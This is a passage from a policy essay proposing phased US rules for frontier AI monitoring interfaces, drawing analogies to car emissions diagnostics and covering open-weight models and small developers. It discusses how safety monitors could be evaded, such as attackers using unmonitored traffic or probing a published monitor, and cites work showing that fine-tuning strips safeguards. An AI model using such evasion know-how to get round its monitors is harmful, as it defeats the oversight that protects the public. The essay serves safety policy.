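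Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act would object to detailed federal requirements. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that "freezing them in place won't work" and that competing independent verifiers could adapt faster. He has a point about statutes, but verifiers who compete for developers' business may also compete to be lenient. Independence did not prevent leniency among the Las Vegas emissions testers. Verifiers would still need common definitions and a regulator that checks their work.

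States could also act first, as California did with cars. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. A separate federal draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would impose a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A state might argue that an interface for deployed models regulates their use rather than their development, but a developer would dispute that.

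### Four stages

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that most AI risk standards predate frontier models and that scientists lack a stable consensus on how to manage the new risks. That is a reason to require the simple signals first. One possible schedule, counted from the day the law passes, is:

| Stage | Providers must supply | What someone has to show first |
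|---|---|---|
| 1. After six months | Identifiers, model and filter versions, separate counts of filter blocks and model refusals, monitoring coverage | Outside readers classify at least 95% of a sample of refusals the same way as the provider |
| 2. After 18 months | Self-tests after updates, fault codes for a few serious harms, published error rates, access for auditors | Two laboratories measure similar error rates for the same monitor, and official and ordinary accounts get similar results |
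| 3. After three years | Hardware evidence of which model and monitors ran | A large service signs its live answers for three months without serious delays or gaps |
| 4. No fixed date | Legal minimums for detection, and automatic pauses after confirmed codes | Reviewers uphold most confirmed codes for a year, and independent records of harm broadly match the interface |

The dates and percentages are illustrative. Hashim and colleagues criticize the SAFE AI Act because most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time in AI. Stage 1 can begin much sooner because providers already have most of the data. Stage 4 has no date because a bad legal minimum could force providers to block thousands of innocent people.

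The regulator also has to be ready. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal rules, notes that a requirement for approval before release can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that, with roughly five frontier labs, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Stage 2 would need people who can run attacks, maintain a secret test set and interpret the results, so the law should fund them before the compliance period begins.

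It is safer to phase in AI monitors by starting with fewer signals and applying each one to all traffic, except where random sampling is good enough. Phasing them in by share of traffic, the way California phased in its electric-car rule by share of vehicles, would be a mistake. If a provider monitored only 40% of its traffic and attackers learned which 40%, they would use the rest. Cars don't have this problem, because a gasoline car without diagnostics doesn't attract extra pollution from other cars.

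Making stage 2 conditional on providers showing that their monitors work would give them little reason to hurry, because they control much of the evidence. A fixed date, however, can arrive before any provider is able to meet it. The car system suggests a compromise. If one provider meets the condition, the stage starts on time for everyone, and the others apply for deficiencies. If none does, the regulator can postpone the stage but must publish the test results and a new date. It could also pay an outside laboratory to try the method on an open-weight model, so that the companies couldn't delay the stage by all holding back.

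### Open-weight models

None of this works when somebody downloads a model and runs it at home, because they can remove any filter or probe. Building the safeguard into the weights doesn't reliably solve the problem. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the fine-tuning procedure could defeat safeguards built to resist fine-tuning.

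The duty could instead depend on who runs the model. A company that serves an open-weight model to paying customers controls the machines and sees the traffic, much as OpenAI or Google does, so it could provide the same interface. If it fine-tunes the model, it should also retest the monitors, since fine-tuning damaged about half of the probes in Duan's experiments. The original developer could publish a reference monitor with its error rates so that each host needn't build one. Attackers could then test attacks against the published monitor, so hosts should add a private one or at least retrain the public one.

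For private users, the law would have to rely on measures taken before release. Evaluators can test the model with its safeguards removed, assuming somebody will remove them. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biological-threat text. The models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt. Filtering is therefore only a partial defense, but it doesn't depend on a monitor that the user can switch off.

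A strict interface for hosted models could push some users toward open models, especially people with bad intentions, who care more about avoiding monitoring than about convenience. This is a reason to keep the interface cheap and private for ordinary users. It is a weak reason to leave hosted models unmonitored, because many people who misuse them won't have the hardware or patience to run a large model themselves.

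### Small developers

Fixed costs are the main problem for small companies. If the monitors, tests and reports cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.05% of annual revenue for a provider that takes in $10 billion, but 25% for a startup that takes in $20 million.

Car regulators give small manufacturers more time. The EPA lets them wait until model year 2030 to meet its 2027 diagnostic rule, and California gave them until 2028 for electric-car data. The delay does little harm because a small manufacturer's few cars cause little pollution, but a single customer could do great damage with a small AI company's model. Regulators should therefore consider a developer's revenue when deciding how much help it gets and how often it reports, but base the monitors they require on the model's capabilities.

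Most small companies don't train frontier models but build products on another company's models. The provider's interface could therefore cover most of their duties, and they would mainly have to leave the monitors on and keep their own tool logs. For the few small developers with a highly capable model, a cloud company could offer certified monitors as a shared service. The regulator could supply the test set for free and give these developers an extra year to introduce signed records, but no extra time for the biological-weapons monitor.
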